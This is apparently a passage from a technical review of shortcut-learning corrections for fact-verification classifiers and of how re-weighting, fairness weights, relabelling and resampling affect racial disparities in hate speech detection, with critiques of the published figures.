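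Later measurements of the product of experts also fall well short of 66.25%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports 61.9%, up from 55.9% without correction. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports 59.95%, up from 55.13%, but with a different kind of bias-only model. This was TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT that saw both claim and evidence, and whose limited capacity was meant to make it learn mainly shortcuts. Development accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Adding some of the ordinary loss back reduced that drop to 0.3 points but lowered the Symmetric score to 57.86%.

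Sanh and colleagues' comparison contains an error that makes phrase re-weighting look useless. They label Schuster and colleagues' method a product of experts and list its accuracy as 85.85% on the development set and 57.46% on the Symmetric set, but those are the unweighted baseline's scores from the five-seed rerun. The re-weighted model scored 85.95% and 61.62%, beating the model with Sanh and colleagues' best Symmetric score on both sets. Their table also lists the development accuracy of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts as 84.46% instead of the originally reported 86.46%.

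### Two versions of the test set

The baseline model in Utama and colleagues' experiment scores 57.9% on one version of the Symmetric set and 64.4% on the other. Schuster and colleagues released the second version with new cases, split into 708 pairs for tuning models and 712 for testing them. The 6.5-point difference between the versions is larger than the gain from re-weighting on either, so scores from different versions can't be meaningfully compared.

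Both 708 and 712 are multiples of four, as they would be if the second version includes the original pairs. That would explain most of the difference. If BERT scores 57.9% on three of every four pairs and its development accuracy of 85.8% on the original, its average is 64.9%. Overcorrecting would also no longer raise accuracy on the second version. The gains on it are smaller, at 2.1 points instead of 3.8 for phrase re-weighting and 1.1 instead of 3.8 for the product of experts.

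### Objections to both kinds of weighting

Xu and colleagues object that phrase weights address only n-grams, while a claim may reveal its label in other ways. For example, a claim's length or the person it mentions might hint at the label even when no single phrase does. A bias-only model can pick up any pattern in the claim, including combinations of phrases that the phrase objective ignores.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a claim-only model may also be right because of a fact it learned in pre-training. The main model will then learn less from that sample, even though it contains no misleading phrase.

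Utama and colleagues also object that the main model learns little from samples that the bias-only model solves, which in effect shrinks the training set. They traced most of the lost in-distribution accuracy of one product of experts, trained on the MNLI inference data, to these samples. Adding the bias-only model back in at test time restored the accuracy but also brought back the errors that the method was meant to remove. Phrase re-weighting is less exposed to this problem because no sample's weight falls below 1, although samples whose labels match a give-away phrase do lose relative influence.

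Confidence regularisation is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy by changing the targets instead of the weights. Utama and colleagues first train an ordinary model, the teacher. They raise each of its probabilities to the power 1 − b, where b is again the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, and rescale them to add up to 1. They then train the main model to reproduce these rescaled probabilities. If the teacher gives two labels 0.95 and 0.05, and b is 0.8, the new targets are about 0.64 and 0.36. The sample keeps its full weight, but it trains the model to be less confident. On FEVER, this was the only method in their comparison that raised development accuracy.

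Xu and colleagues add that the bias-only model's probabilities are often inaccurate, which can lower the weight of samples that contain no shortcut. In their experiments, recalibrating these probabilities raised the accuracy of the product of experts on the Symmetric pairs from 76.43% to as much as 78.55%. This gain is consistent with overconfidence distorting the correction.

### Subtracting the claim-only prediction

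Xu and colleagues leave the training loss alone and correct the predictions afterwards. Their method, CLEVER, trains two separate BERT models, one on claims with evidence and one on claims alone. At test time it subtracts the second model's output from the first model's:

corrected output = output(claim, evidence) − output(claim)

In one example of CLEVER, the claim and the evidence both list the US states that allowed electrocution in 2014, but one list ends with Idaho and the other with Virginia. The model with evidence gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.89, and the claim-only model gives it 0.98. CLEVER subtracts the claim-only probabilities from those with evidence, which leaves −0.09 for SUPPORTS and +0.09 for REFUTES. It correctly answers REFUTES because adding the evidence slightly lowered the probability of SUPPORTS.

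With two labels and plain subtraction, CLEVER always chooses the label whose probability rises when the model is given the evidence. This suits the Symmetric pairs, where the claim alone should not affect the prediction. On ordinary data, it can choose the wrong label when the claim-only model gives one label a probability close to 1. If that model gives SUPPORTS 0.99 and the model with evidence gives it 0.98, CLEVER predicts REFUTES. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related failure, in which subtraction removes useful information about a claim that contains no obvious shortcut.

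They compared CLEVER with other methods on three test sets derived from FEVER, with five runs each:

| Method | Symmetric | Hard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.08 | 78.05 | 61.93 |
| Phrase re-weighting | 73.39 | 78.43 | 64.52 |
| Product of experts | 76.43 | 80.51 | 67.21 |
| CLEVER | 84.73 | 90.17 | 68.34 |

CrossAug, a data augmentation method, reached 78.88% on the Symmetric set. The Adversarial set consists of 766 samples from earlier attacks on fact-verification systems. The Hard set has 3,317 development samples that a claim-only model gets wrong. Its design favours CLEVER because, with two labels, subtracting the output of a model that leans towards the wrong answer always moves the prediction towards the right one. The main comparison doesn't include ordinary development data, where a loss of accuracy would show.

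Xu and colleagues' baseline scores 72.08% on the Symmetric set, about 14 points above the other baselines on version 1, because they left the NOT ENOUGH INFO samples out of training. They do not analyse the difference, but one likely reason the omission helps is that a model with only two labels cannot get a pair wrong by answering NOT ENOUGH INFO. Leaving out these samples changed the score more than any of the corrections did, so CLEVER's 84.73% is not comparable with the results near 60%.

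Phrase re-weighting gains only 1.3 points here, compared with about four in the other five-run experiments. Leaving out one class changes the class balance, which may partly explain the smaller gain. Xu and colleagues also describe the method as lowering the weight of claims that contain phrases with a high LMI, whereas the published objective covers all phrases and raises the weight of the exceptions. If their implementation followed that description, the 73.39% is the result for a different method.

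### Recent results and larger models

InterpoLL, a method from Korakakis and colleagues, has the best recent result for BERT-base in the usual three-label setting. It treats training samples that TinyBERT gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcuts. It mixes the main model's internal representation of every other sample with that of a random exception with the same label, and the exception contributes up to half of the mixture. This makes the shortcuts less predictive of the label. On FEVER, InterpoLL scored 68.7% on the Symmetric set, against 55.9% for ordinary training. Judging by the baseline score, they appear to have used version 1 of that set. InterpoLL lost 0.6 points of in-distribution accuracy, while the product of experts lost 1.9.

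The same study shows how much depends on the model. These are Symmetric scores for some of the larger models:

| Model | Ordinary training | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT2-large | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| T5-3B | 72.4 | 79.7 |

Without any correction, BERT-large scores 9.3 points higher than BERT-base, more than twice the gain from phrase re-weighting on BERT-base. T5-3B, with three billion parameters, scores higher after ordinary training than BERT-base does with InterpoLL. But larger models still benefit from a correction, which adds 7.3 points for T5-3B.

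A model can score higher and still retain information about the shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues tested how easily a simple probe could recover three shortcuts, including negation, from models trained on MNLI. The probe recovered all three more easily after training with a product of experts than after ordinary training. The model may still represent the phrase but give it less influence on the answer.

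Bias-only weighting still lowers in-distribution accuracy. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses a product of experts as a baseline on MNLI and on HANS, a test set that penalises models for inferring entailment from shared words. The product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 69.8%, but it lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.6% to 83.3% and made training take about 1.7 times as long. Phrase re-weighting needs no second model during training, but none of these studies tested it on a model larger than BERT-base, so it is unknown whether its gain of about four points would carry over to a model that already scores 72%.

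## What re-weighting does to racial disparities in hate speech detection

A hate speech classifier that relies on give-away phrases can treat groups of people differently, because phrases associated with the label "offensive" may be everyday language in one dialect and rare in another. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found such a disparity for African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. They trained simple classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and applied them to new tweets. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers assigned AAE tweets to classes such as hate or sexism more often than they did tweets in the English typical of white Americans.

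A year later, Mozafari and colleagues tested whether phrase re-weighting reduces such disparities.

### The experiment on tweets

The study used two training sets. The Waseem data consist of 19,697 tweets, of which 11% are labelled Racism, 21% Sexism and 68% Neither. The Davidson data, from an earlier project that Davidson also led, consist of 24,783 tweets, of which 6% are labelled Hate, 77% Offensive and 17% Neither. The bigrams with the highest LMI partly reflect how researchers collected the tweets. Those for Racism often contain "islam" or "muslims", those for Sexism "women" or "feminism", and those for Hate and Offensive contain slurs and vulgar words.

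Mozafari and colleagues computed bigram weights with Schuster and colleagues' formulas and fine-tuned BERT on each dataset with and without the weights. They applied the classifiers to 10,000 AAE-aligned and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from a collection of 59.2 million. A statistical model had estimated from the wording of each tweet how much of its language was typical of each of four demographic groups. A tweet counted as AAE-aligned if the estimate was above 80% for Black Americans and below 10% for Hispanic and Asian Americans together. The criterion for white-aligned tweets was analogous. The two sets of tweets therefore differ in dialect, and the race of the people who wrote them is unknown.

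The flagging rates below are the average probabilities that the classifiers gave to each class, and the ratio divides the AAE-aligned rate by the white-aligned one:

| Class | AAE-aligned, before | White-aligned, before | Ratio, before | AAE-aligned, after | White-aligned, after | Ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism (Waseem) | 4.9% | 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.7 |
| Sexism (Waseem) | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.9 | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.6 |
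| Hate (Davidson) | 5.8% | 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Offensive (Davidson) | 36.0% | 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.8 |

Re-weighting lowered all four ratios, though all remained above 1. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that it reduces racial bias but leaves a substantial amount.

### Ratios and absolute gaps

The conclusion doesn't hold for Sexism if disparity is measured by the difference between the rates instead of their ratio. The share of AAE-aligned tweets labeled sexist rose from 16.2% to 23.5%, and the gap between the groups widened from 10.7 to 14.3 percentage points. The ratio fell only because the white-aligned rate rose proportionally more. Mozafari and colleagues write in their discussion that re-weighting made the classifier less likely to label AAE-aligned tweets as sexist, which contradicts their figures.

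Adding the two harmful classes in each dataset shows the overall effect on users. With the Waseem data, re-weighting raised the total for AAE-aligned tweets from 21.1% to 26.3%, and for white-aligned tweets from 6.0% to 9.9%. A moderation system built on this classifier would have flagged more AAE-aligned tweets after re-weighting. With the Davidson data, the total for AAE-aligned tweets fell from 41.8% to 23.6%, and for white-aligned tweets from 16.9% to 13.7%, so both the difference and the ratio between the two groups shrank.

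The largest improvement, from 10.6 to 3.7 for Racism, is also the hardest to interpret. The ratio's denominator, the white-aligned rate, is so small that its rise from 0.5% to 0.7% would have lowered the ratio to about 7 on its own. The original ratio is also odd, because Davidson and colleagues found ratios of 0.5 and 1.0 for Racism when they trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, separately on the two datasets that make up the Waseem data.

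Mozafari and colleagues suspect that BERT learned the association in pre-training, since most of the AAE-aligned tweets it labelled as racist contained slurs. Davidson and colleagues found two spellings of the most common racial slur in only 4 and 10 tweets in the same training data. If that slur caused the high ratio, there were very few relevant tweets to re-weight, and it is unclear why bigram weights should have helped.

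### Significance tests that do not fit the rates

Mozafari and colleagues used a t-test for each class to check whether the two groups' rates differed, and they report p below 0.001 for all of them. But for Hate after re-weighting they report t = 1.8, which corresponds to p of about 0.07 with 10,000 tweets per group.

The t-value itself must also be wrong. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of p have a variance of at most p(1 − p), so averages of 4.3% and 3.1% over 10,000 tweets each imply a t of at least 4.5. By the same calculation, five of the eight reported t-values are too small for the rates beside them. For Offensive, the reported t rises from 17.9 before re-weighting to 120.6 after it, although the gap shrinks by more than half. The minimum possible values are about 36 before and 17 after, so the two reported figures may have been swapped.

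If the rates are correct, all the differences between the groups are statistically significant, including the one for Hate. But these tests compare dialects, not results before and after re-weighting. Testing the effect of re-weighting would require several training runs with different random seeds, and Mozafari and colleagues give only one set of rates. They also tried four ways of fine-tuning BERT and reported the rates for the one that reduced the disparities most, which makes the method look better than it would on average.

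### The part that class balancing could play

The weights also balance the classes, so a model becomes more likely to predict rare classes and less likely to predict common ones, regardless of dialect.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Divide each average probability by the class's share of the training tweets, then rescale the three results to add up to 1. This gives the rates that a change from the original class shares to equal thirds would produce by itself, if every tweet in a group had that group's average probabilities:

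| Class | Ratio, before | Ratio, classes balanced only | Ratio, re-weighted | Gap, before | Gap, classes balanced only | Gap, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Sexism | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| Hate | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| Offensive | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 21.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 |

The calculation overstates the shifts because real predictions are often close to 0 or 1 and change less, so the direction of each shift is more informative than its size. For Sexism, class balancing alone would produce the lower ratio and wider gap that Mozafari and colleagues found. For Offensive, which makes up 77% of the training tweets, class balancing can explain the lower rates and the smaller gap, but not the lower ratio.

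Hate provides better evidence that balancing the phrases had an effect separate from class balancing. It is the rarest class, so class balancing should have raised its rate in both groups, yet the rate for AAE-aligned tweets fell from 5.8% to 4.3%. The same argument applies to Racism, subject to the doubts already mentioned about that class. Neither Mozafari and colleagues nor Schuster and colleagues report a run with class weights alone.

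### The cost on the original test data

They also measured how well the classifiers reproduced the human labels on held-out tweets from the two datasets. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the tweets assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of the tweets in the class that the classifier finds):

| Data | Precision, before | Precision, after | Recall, before | Recall, after | F1, before | F1, after |
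|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 81 | 76 | 81 | 79 | 81 | 78 |
| Davidson | 91 | 85 | 90 | 88 | 91 | 86 |

Mozafari and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to phrase-label correlations that the test data share with the training data, as Schuster and colleagues did for FEVER. Evening out the classes would also lower F1 on test data this unbalanced.

They describe F1 as macro-averaged, which would mean that every class counts equally, but their results for a closely related model show an average weighted by class size. That model was BERT with an extra convolutional layer and no sample weights. On the Davidson data, its F1 scores are about 96 for Offensive, 92 for Neither and 39 for Hate. The plain average is 75, whereas the weighted average is 92, the figure they report.

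The reported score therefore hardly depends on hate detection. If that model had stopped detecting hate altogether, the overall score would have fallen by only about two points. The model was already labelling 63% of hateful tweets as offensive rather than hateful. We can't tell from the drop from 91 to 86 whether re-weighting made hate easier or harder to detect, which a moderator would most want to know.

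### Flagging rates and error rates

Nobody had labelled the 20,000 tweets in the comparison as hateful or harmless. Mozafari and colleagues could therefore measure how often the classifiers flagged each group, but not how often they were wrong. These correspond to two definitions of fairness. Let Y be a tweet's true label, with 1 for abusive and 0 for harmless, let Ŷ be the classifier's prediction and let Z be the group:

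- *Statistical parity* requires equal flagging rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) is the same for every group.
- *Equalized odds* requires equal error rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, Z) is the same for every group, both among harmless tweets (Y = 0) and among abusive ones (Y = 1).

A classifier can satisfy either definition and violate the other. Suppose group A and group B each write 1,000 tweets, and 200 of group A's and 100 of group B's are abusive. If a classifier catches 80% of the abusive tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it flags 160 + 40 = 200 tweets from group A and 80 + 45 = 125 from group B. The error rates are equal, but the flagging ratio is 1.6.

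Now suppose each group writes 100 abusive tweets and the classifier flags 125 tweets from each. It flags 80 abusive and 45 harmless tweets from group A, and 35 abusive and 90 harmless tweets from group B. The flagging rates are equal, but the classifier wrongly flags twice as many tweets from group B.

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2020) proves that when abuse is equally common in all groups, equal error rates guarantee equal flagging rates. The reverse is not true, as the second example shows. Using flagging rates as evidence of unequal errors therefore requires an assumption about how common abuse is in each group.

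Davidson and colleagues expected racist tweets to be more common in the white-aligned group, because African Americans are often the targets of racism, and saw no reason to expect a difference for sexism. If they are right about racism, even a ratio of 1 would be unfair to AAE speakers. They concede that true differences between the groups could explain some of their results, and that the model used to infer dialect may rely on the same words as the hate speech classifiers.

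Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a neural network on the Davidson data and used the dataset's own labels to measure its error rates on held-out tweets. It wrongly labelled 46% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as Offensive, compared with 9% of the non-offensive white-aligned ones. On the Founta data, a larger set of about 100,000 tweets, the corresponding error rates for the label Abusive were 26% and 4.5%.

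Overall accuracy on the Davidson data was nevertheless higher for AAE tweets, at 94% against 88%. The annotators had probably labelled most of these tweets Offensive, so a classifier that almost always predicts Offensive for AAE tweets scores well. The labels in these datasets contribute to the racial disparity, so error rates computed from them are an unreliable measure of it.

### Labels that are biased against a dialect

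In both datasets, Sap and colleagues found that tweets with more AAE features were more likely to have a harmful label. The correlation was 0.42 for Offensive in the Davidson data and 0.35 for Abusive in the Founta data. They then tested how annotators judge such tweets by having crowdsourcing workers rate 1,351 of them, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the text, another also saw the dialect that a model had inferred, and a third saw the author's likely race.

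Workers who saw only the text said that an AAE tweet could offend somebody in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect and to 30.1% when they knew the likely race. The extra instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some may have given the answer the instructions suggested. About three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment still shows that the label depends on information that annotators of the widely used datasets did not have.

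Re-weighting does not correct wrong labels. Suppose that a harmless AAE phrase appears in 100 harmless tweets, and annotators labelled 80 of them Offensive. Phrase re-weighting with two classes would count the other 20 four times, so a model given only the phrase would estimate a 50% chance that the tweet is offensive. This is better than 80%, but the correct figure is zero. Larger weights on those 20 tweets would lower the estimate further, but they would do the same for a phrase that really is abusive in 80% of its uses, because the proportion of Offensive labels is the same in both cases. If annotators had labelled all 100 tweets Offensive, no weights could change the estimate from 100%.

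The 80 mislabelled tweets also keep at least their original weight in the loss, so the model still learns from them to treat their other words as signs of offence. In AAE tweets, such signs are spread over many words. Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn, and almost all the correlations between dialect and label persisted. The exception was in the Founta data, where removing tweets containing a reclaimed racial slur reduced the correlation between AAE and the label Hateful from 0.14 to 0.05, but slightly increased the correlation between AAE and Abusive.

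Davidson and colleagues found something similar when they compared only tweets containing the same keyword. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, a classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 7.4% of the AAE-aligned ones as hate and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Since all of these tweets contain the insult, the difference must come from the rest of the text.

The Waseem data also rely heavily on a few users. According to Sap and colleagues, one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the larger of the two source datasets, and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can learn these users' habits instead of what makes a tweet racist or sexist, and re-weighting phrases cannot add the missing variety of authors.

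### Weights designed for fairness

Phrase re-weighting doesn't use information about social groups. Other researchers have designed sample weights specifically to make classifiers fairer, and they differ in what they assume went wrong with the data.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the labels are correct but the sample is skewed. They imagine an ideal distribution Q in which mentioning a group, as in "gay" or "Muslim", carries no information about toxicity. The actual dataset, with distribution P, contains a selection of samples from Q, and the chance of being selected depends only on the label y and the identity terms z. If the selection also leaves the frequency of each term unchanged, the weights

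w = Q(y) / P(y|z)

make the expected loss on the actual data equal to the loss on the ideal data. Zhang and colleagues set Q(y) to the label's overall share of the dataset.

In one dataset of Wikipedia comments, 57.4% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. If we ignore other terms, re-weighting gives a toxic comment containing "gay" a weight of 0.096 / 0.574 ≈ 0.17 and a non-toxic one a weight of 0.904 / 0.426 ≈ 2.12. In the weighted data, 9.6% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, matching the overall rate.

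Phrase re-weighting would instead aim to make toxic comments 50% of the weighted comments containing each phrase. Only 13.1% of comments containing "black" are toxic, so the toxic ones would need more than six times the weight of the non-toxic ones. Most neutral words would change similarly, so "black" would not stand out, but the classifier would label far more comments toxic. Zhang and colleagues' weights avoid this side effect because they don't change the overall class balance.

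They tested the method on three datasets with small neural networks, averaging over ten runs. To measure errors, they inserted identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a ...", whose correct labels are known in advance. For each term they took the difference between its false positive rate and the overall one, and added up the absolute values. They did the same for false negatives. The table also gives the AUC on the original test data, which is the chance that the model scores a random toxic text higher than a random non-toxic one:

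| Dataset | Test AUC, before | Test AUC, after | False positive differences, before | False positive differences, after | False negative differences, before | False negative differences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | 0.920 | 0.897 | 0.147 | 0.057 | 0.204 | 0.086 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.956 | 7.41 | 4.80 | 3.67 | 2.49 |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 0.928 | 0.922 | 3.09 | 0.09 | 3.32 | 2.54 |

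The sums for the last two datasets cover 50 groups each, so 3.09 corresponds to an average difference of about six percentage points, which the weights nearly eliminated. The difference in false negatives on the same data was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues warn that a useless classifier that gives every sentence the same label would score a perfect zero on both sums. That did not happen here. The overall false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, and the false negative rate fell from 6.8% to 6.1%. The weights performed about as well as adding new training samples to balance the identity terms.

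This is stronger evidence than Mozafari and colleagues' comparison, because it measures errors against known labels and averages over several runs. But the templates are artificial, and the method requires a list of identity terms, which a dialect doesn't have. The assumption that the labels are correct is also doubtful for AAE.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from the opposite assumption, that the labels themselves are biased. They suppose that annotators try to be accurate and depart from the true label probabilities only as far as their bias requires. If the distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, then

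y_bias(y|x) ∝ y_true(y|x) · exp(−Σₖ λₖcₖ(x, y))

Each function cₖ expresses a fairness requirement, such as statistical parity for one group, and λₖ measures how strongly the labels violate it. The method cancels the bias by weighting each sample in proportion to exp(Σₖ λₖcₖ(x, y)), scaled so that the weights for the possible labels of x add up to 1. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of texts. Since the λₖ are unknown, their algorithm trains a classifier, measures how far it violates the requirements, adjusts the λₖ and trains again.

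For statistical parity, the formula means that bias multiplies the odds of the label Offensive by the same factor for every tweet in a group. Suppose an ambiguous AAE tweet has a 20% chance of being offensive, or odds of 1 to 4, and bias multiplies those odds by four. Annotators then label such tweets offensive half the time. Giving the tweets labeled harmless four times the weight of those labeled offensive restores the 20%.

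This result is compatible with the claim that weights can't repair biased labels, because the theorem excludes the hardest cases. A tweet that is certainly harmless has odds of zero, and zero multiplied by four is still zero, so in this model annotators never mislabel it. Real annotators do mislabel harmless tweets. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on crowdsourced labels, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% likely to be toxic and "I saw him yesterday" only 6%, although AAE speakers understand the two as equivalent. The model also uses one factor for a whole group, which is unrealistic if annotators react to particular words. Finally, the correction can only be as good as the fairness requirement, and choosing statistical parity assumes that abuse is equally common in every group.

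*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) also shows that how well a correction works depends heavily on the model of the bias. It analyses weights that make positive labels as common in a disadvantaged group as in the other group. Under its model of labelling bias, these weights correct well for the bias, as does requiring equal true positive rates, but requiring equalized odds or statistical parity does not.

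### Correcting the labels instead

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared correcting the training method with correcting the labels. They used the Founta data, reduced to toxic and non-toxic tweets, and RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. One of their methods was learned-mixin, with a bias-only model that took just the estimated dialect of each tweet as input.

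To correct the labels, the researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite toxic AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet non-toxic, they relabeled the original as non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

Zhou and colleagues measured false positives on AAE tweets from the Founta test data. They also measured flagging rates on 12,000 tweets from authors who had reported their own race, which avoids having to infer it from the wording:

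| Training | False positive rate, AAE tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% | 1.74 |
| Learned-mixin (dialect) | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 16.67% | 8.28% | 13.24% | 1.60 |
| Corrected labels | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% | 1.53 |

Learned-mixin barely changed either measure. Correcting the labels lowered the false positive rate by about four points and F1 by 0.7 points. Part of the drop in F1 may not be real, because the test labels have the same bias. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than correcting a model trained on biased labels.

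The result for racial disparity is less certain than that for dialect. Training on a random third of the data, which should not correct anything, lowered the ratio to 1.60, most of the way to the 1.53 achieved with corrected labels. The flagging rate for African American authors fell by two points with corrected labels and rose with the random third. But the procedure can only remove toxic labels from AAE tweets, so some reduction is expected. Zhou and colleagues present the procedure as a proof of concept and caution against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE.

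The two fairness measures can also move in opposite directions. One method that filtered the training data reduced the false positive rate on AAE tweets to 13.7% but raised the ratio between African American and white authors to 1.84.

Zhou and colleagues left phrase re-weighting for future work, but they did try their other methods on the Davidson data, with poor results. The dataset's creators had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon, and 83% of the tweets were labeled toxic. A version of learned-mixin meant to reduce reliance on slurs, swear words and identity terms raised the false positive rate for tweets with swear words from 64% to 73%. A dataset collected this way has few harmless tweets with such words, so phrase re-weighting would have to give those few very large weights.

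## Re-weighting compared with resampling and filtering

Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and adjust which samples the model trains on and how often. *Oversampling* repeats samples, so a claim with a weight of 4 appears four times in the training set. *Subsampling* deletes randomly chosen samples from groups that are too large. *Weighted sampling* keeps the dataset as it is but draws some samples more often than others. *Filtering* deletes samples by a rule, for example because they contain a phrase spuriously correlated with a label.

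### The same expected loss

Suppose that each training step draws one sample, and that sample i comes up with probability

qᵢ = (1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾) / W, where W = Σⱼ (1 + α⁽ʲ⁾)

The expected loss of a draw is then

Σᵢ qᵢ · L(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾) = (1/W) · Σᵢ (1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾) · L(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾)

If training examples are sampled with probability proportional to their weights, the expected loss is the weighted loss of Schuster and colleagues divided by W, the sum of the weights. Both losses are therefore minimized by the same parameters, and their gradients agree on average up to the same constant. Sampling can use the phrase weights directly, whereas oversampling would have to round a weight of 2.36 to two copies.

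### Noise and unseen samples

Individual training steps still differ. Take the ten claims with "did not" again, eight REFUTES with a weight of 1 and two SUPPORTS with a weight of 4, and a model with one score for the phrase. At a score of zero, every claim has a gradient of the same size, 0.5, and the two labels pull in opposite directions. If we scale the weights to average 1, a single draw gives:

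| Method | REFUTES claim | SUPPORTS claim | Average gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | −0.31, in 80% of draws | +1.25, in 20% of draws | 0 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sampling | −0.5, in 50% of draws | +0.5, in 50% of draws | 0 | 0.25 |

The weighted loss has 1.56 times the variance of weighted sampling because it takes rare, large steps instead of frequent, small ones. In general, when the gradients are equally large and cancel out, this ratio is the sum of p²/f over the labels, where f is a label's share of the claims and p is its share of the weight. For the phrase "at least one" in FEVER, the ratio is about 5.

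*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that this noise can change what a model learns. In its toy problem, one group of samples pulls a single parameter towards −1 and another pulls it towards +1. The second group makes up 60% of the population, so +1 is the better solution. That group makes up only 10% of the training data, so its samples need a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, each weighted step from that group overshoots +1 and doubles the distance to it. A parameter that starts at 1.1 soon overshoots far enough to settle at −1. With weighted sampling, a step from that group at the same learning rate halves the distance. The better solution is stable for learning rates up to 2 with weighted sampling, but only up to 1/3 with the weighted loss.

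Lower learning rates prevent the overshooting, but An and colleagues found that in a similar problem, training with weights still tended to reach the worse solution if the second group was rare enough in the data. Their analysis uses one sample per step, whereas text classifiers average the gradient over a batch. Averaging reduces the noise, but a claim with a weight of 32 still carries about half the total weight of a batch in which the other 31 claims have a weight of 1.

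A drawback of weighted sampling is that it leaves out some samples by chance, whereas a weighted loss uses every sample in every epoch. In a large dataset with the same proportions as the ten claims, weighted sampling would draw a REFUTES claim 0.625 times per epoch on average. About 54% of REFUTES claims would not appear in the first epoch, and 15% would still be unseen after three.

### Why deleting samples can work when weights do not

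If a model can fit all its training data, duplicating or re-weighting samples does not change the maximum-margin solution that the model approaches in long training. Deleting samples can change it, because the solution depends on which samples the dataset contains.

The ten claims show the difference for a model that can't read the evidence but can memorise each claim. In its maximum-margin solution, "did not" has a positive score because there are more distinct REFUTES claims than SUPPORTS claims. Deleting six of the eight REFUTES claims leaves two of each, and the score is then zero no matter how long training continues.

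Deletion leaves only four claims, whereas the weighted claims have an effective sample size of 6.4. In the linear regression that Holstege and colleagues analyse, the variance of the fitted model is proportional to the same sum of p²/f as the gradient noise. With these proportions, weighting raises the variance by a factor of 1.56 and deletion by a factor of 2.5. Weighted sampling makes the steps less noisy but doesn't reduce this variance, because it adds no new samples. Deletion should therefore do worse than weighting in a model too small to memorise its data, but may do better in a model large enough to memorise it.

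### Weights that make group and label independent

The comparison between weighting and sampling is older than today's text classifiers. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train classifiers on records of past decisions that had favoured one group. They gave each record the weight

w = P(group) · P(label) / P(group, label)

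The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it is. Zhang and colleagues' weights for toxic comments have the same form. In an example with ten job applicants, employers accepted four of five men and two of five women:

| Applicants | Number | Weight for independence | Weighted number | Weight for an even spread | Weighted number |
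|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The weights for independence give men and women the same 60% acceptance rate, which is also the overall rate in the original data. The last two columns use the target of phrase re-weighting, which changes both rates, and therefore the overall rate, to 50%.

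For FEVER claims containing "did not", the formula would give SUPPORTS claims a weight of 5.0, REFUTES claims 0.25 and NOT ENOUGH INFO claims 4.1, without changing the class balance. But it handles only one feature at a time. To cover all phrases at once, each group would have to be a combination of phrases, and nearly every claim would then be in a group by itself, with only one label. This is why phrase re-weighting needs an optimiser instead of a formula.

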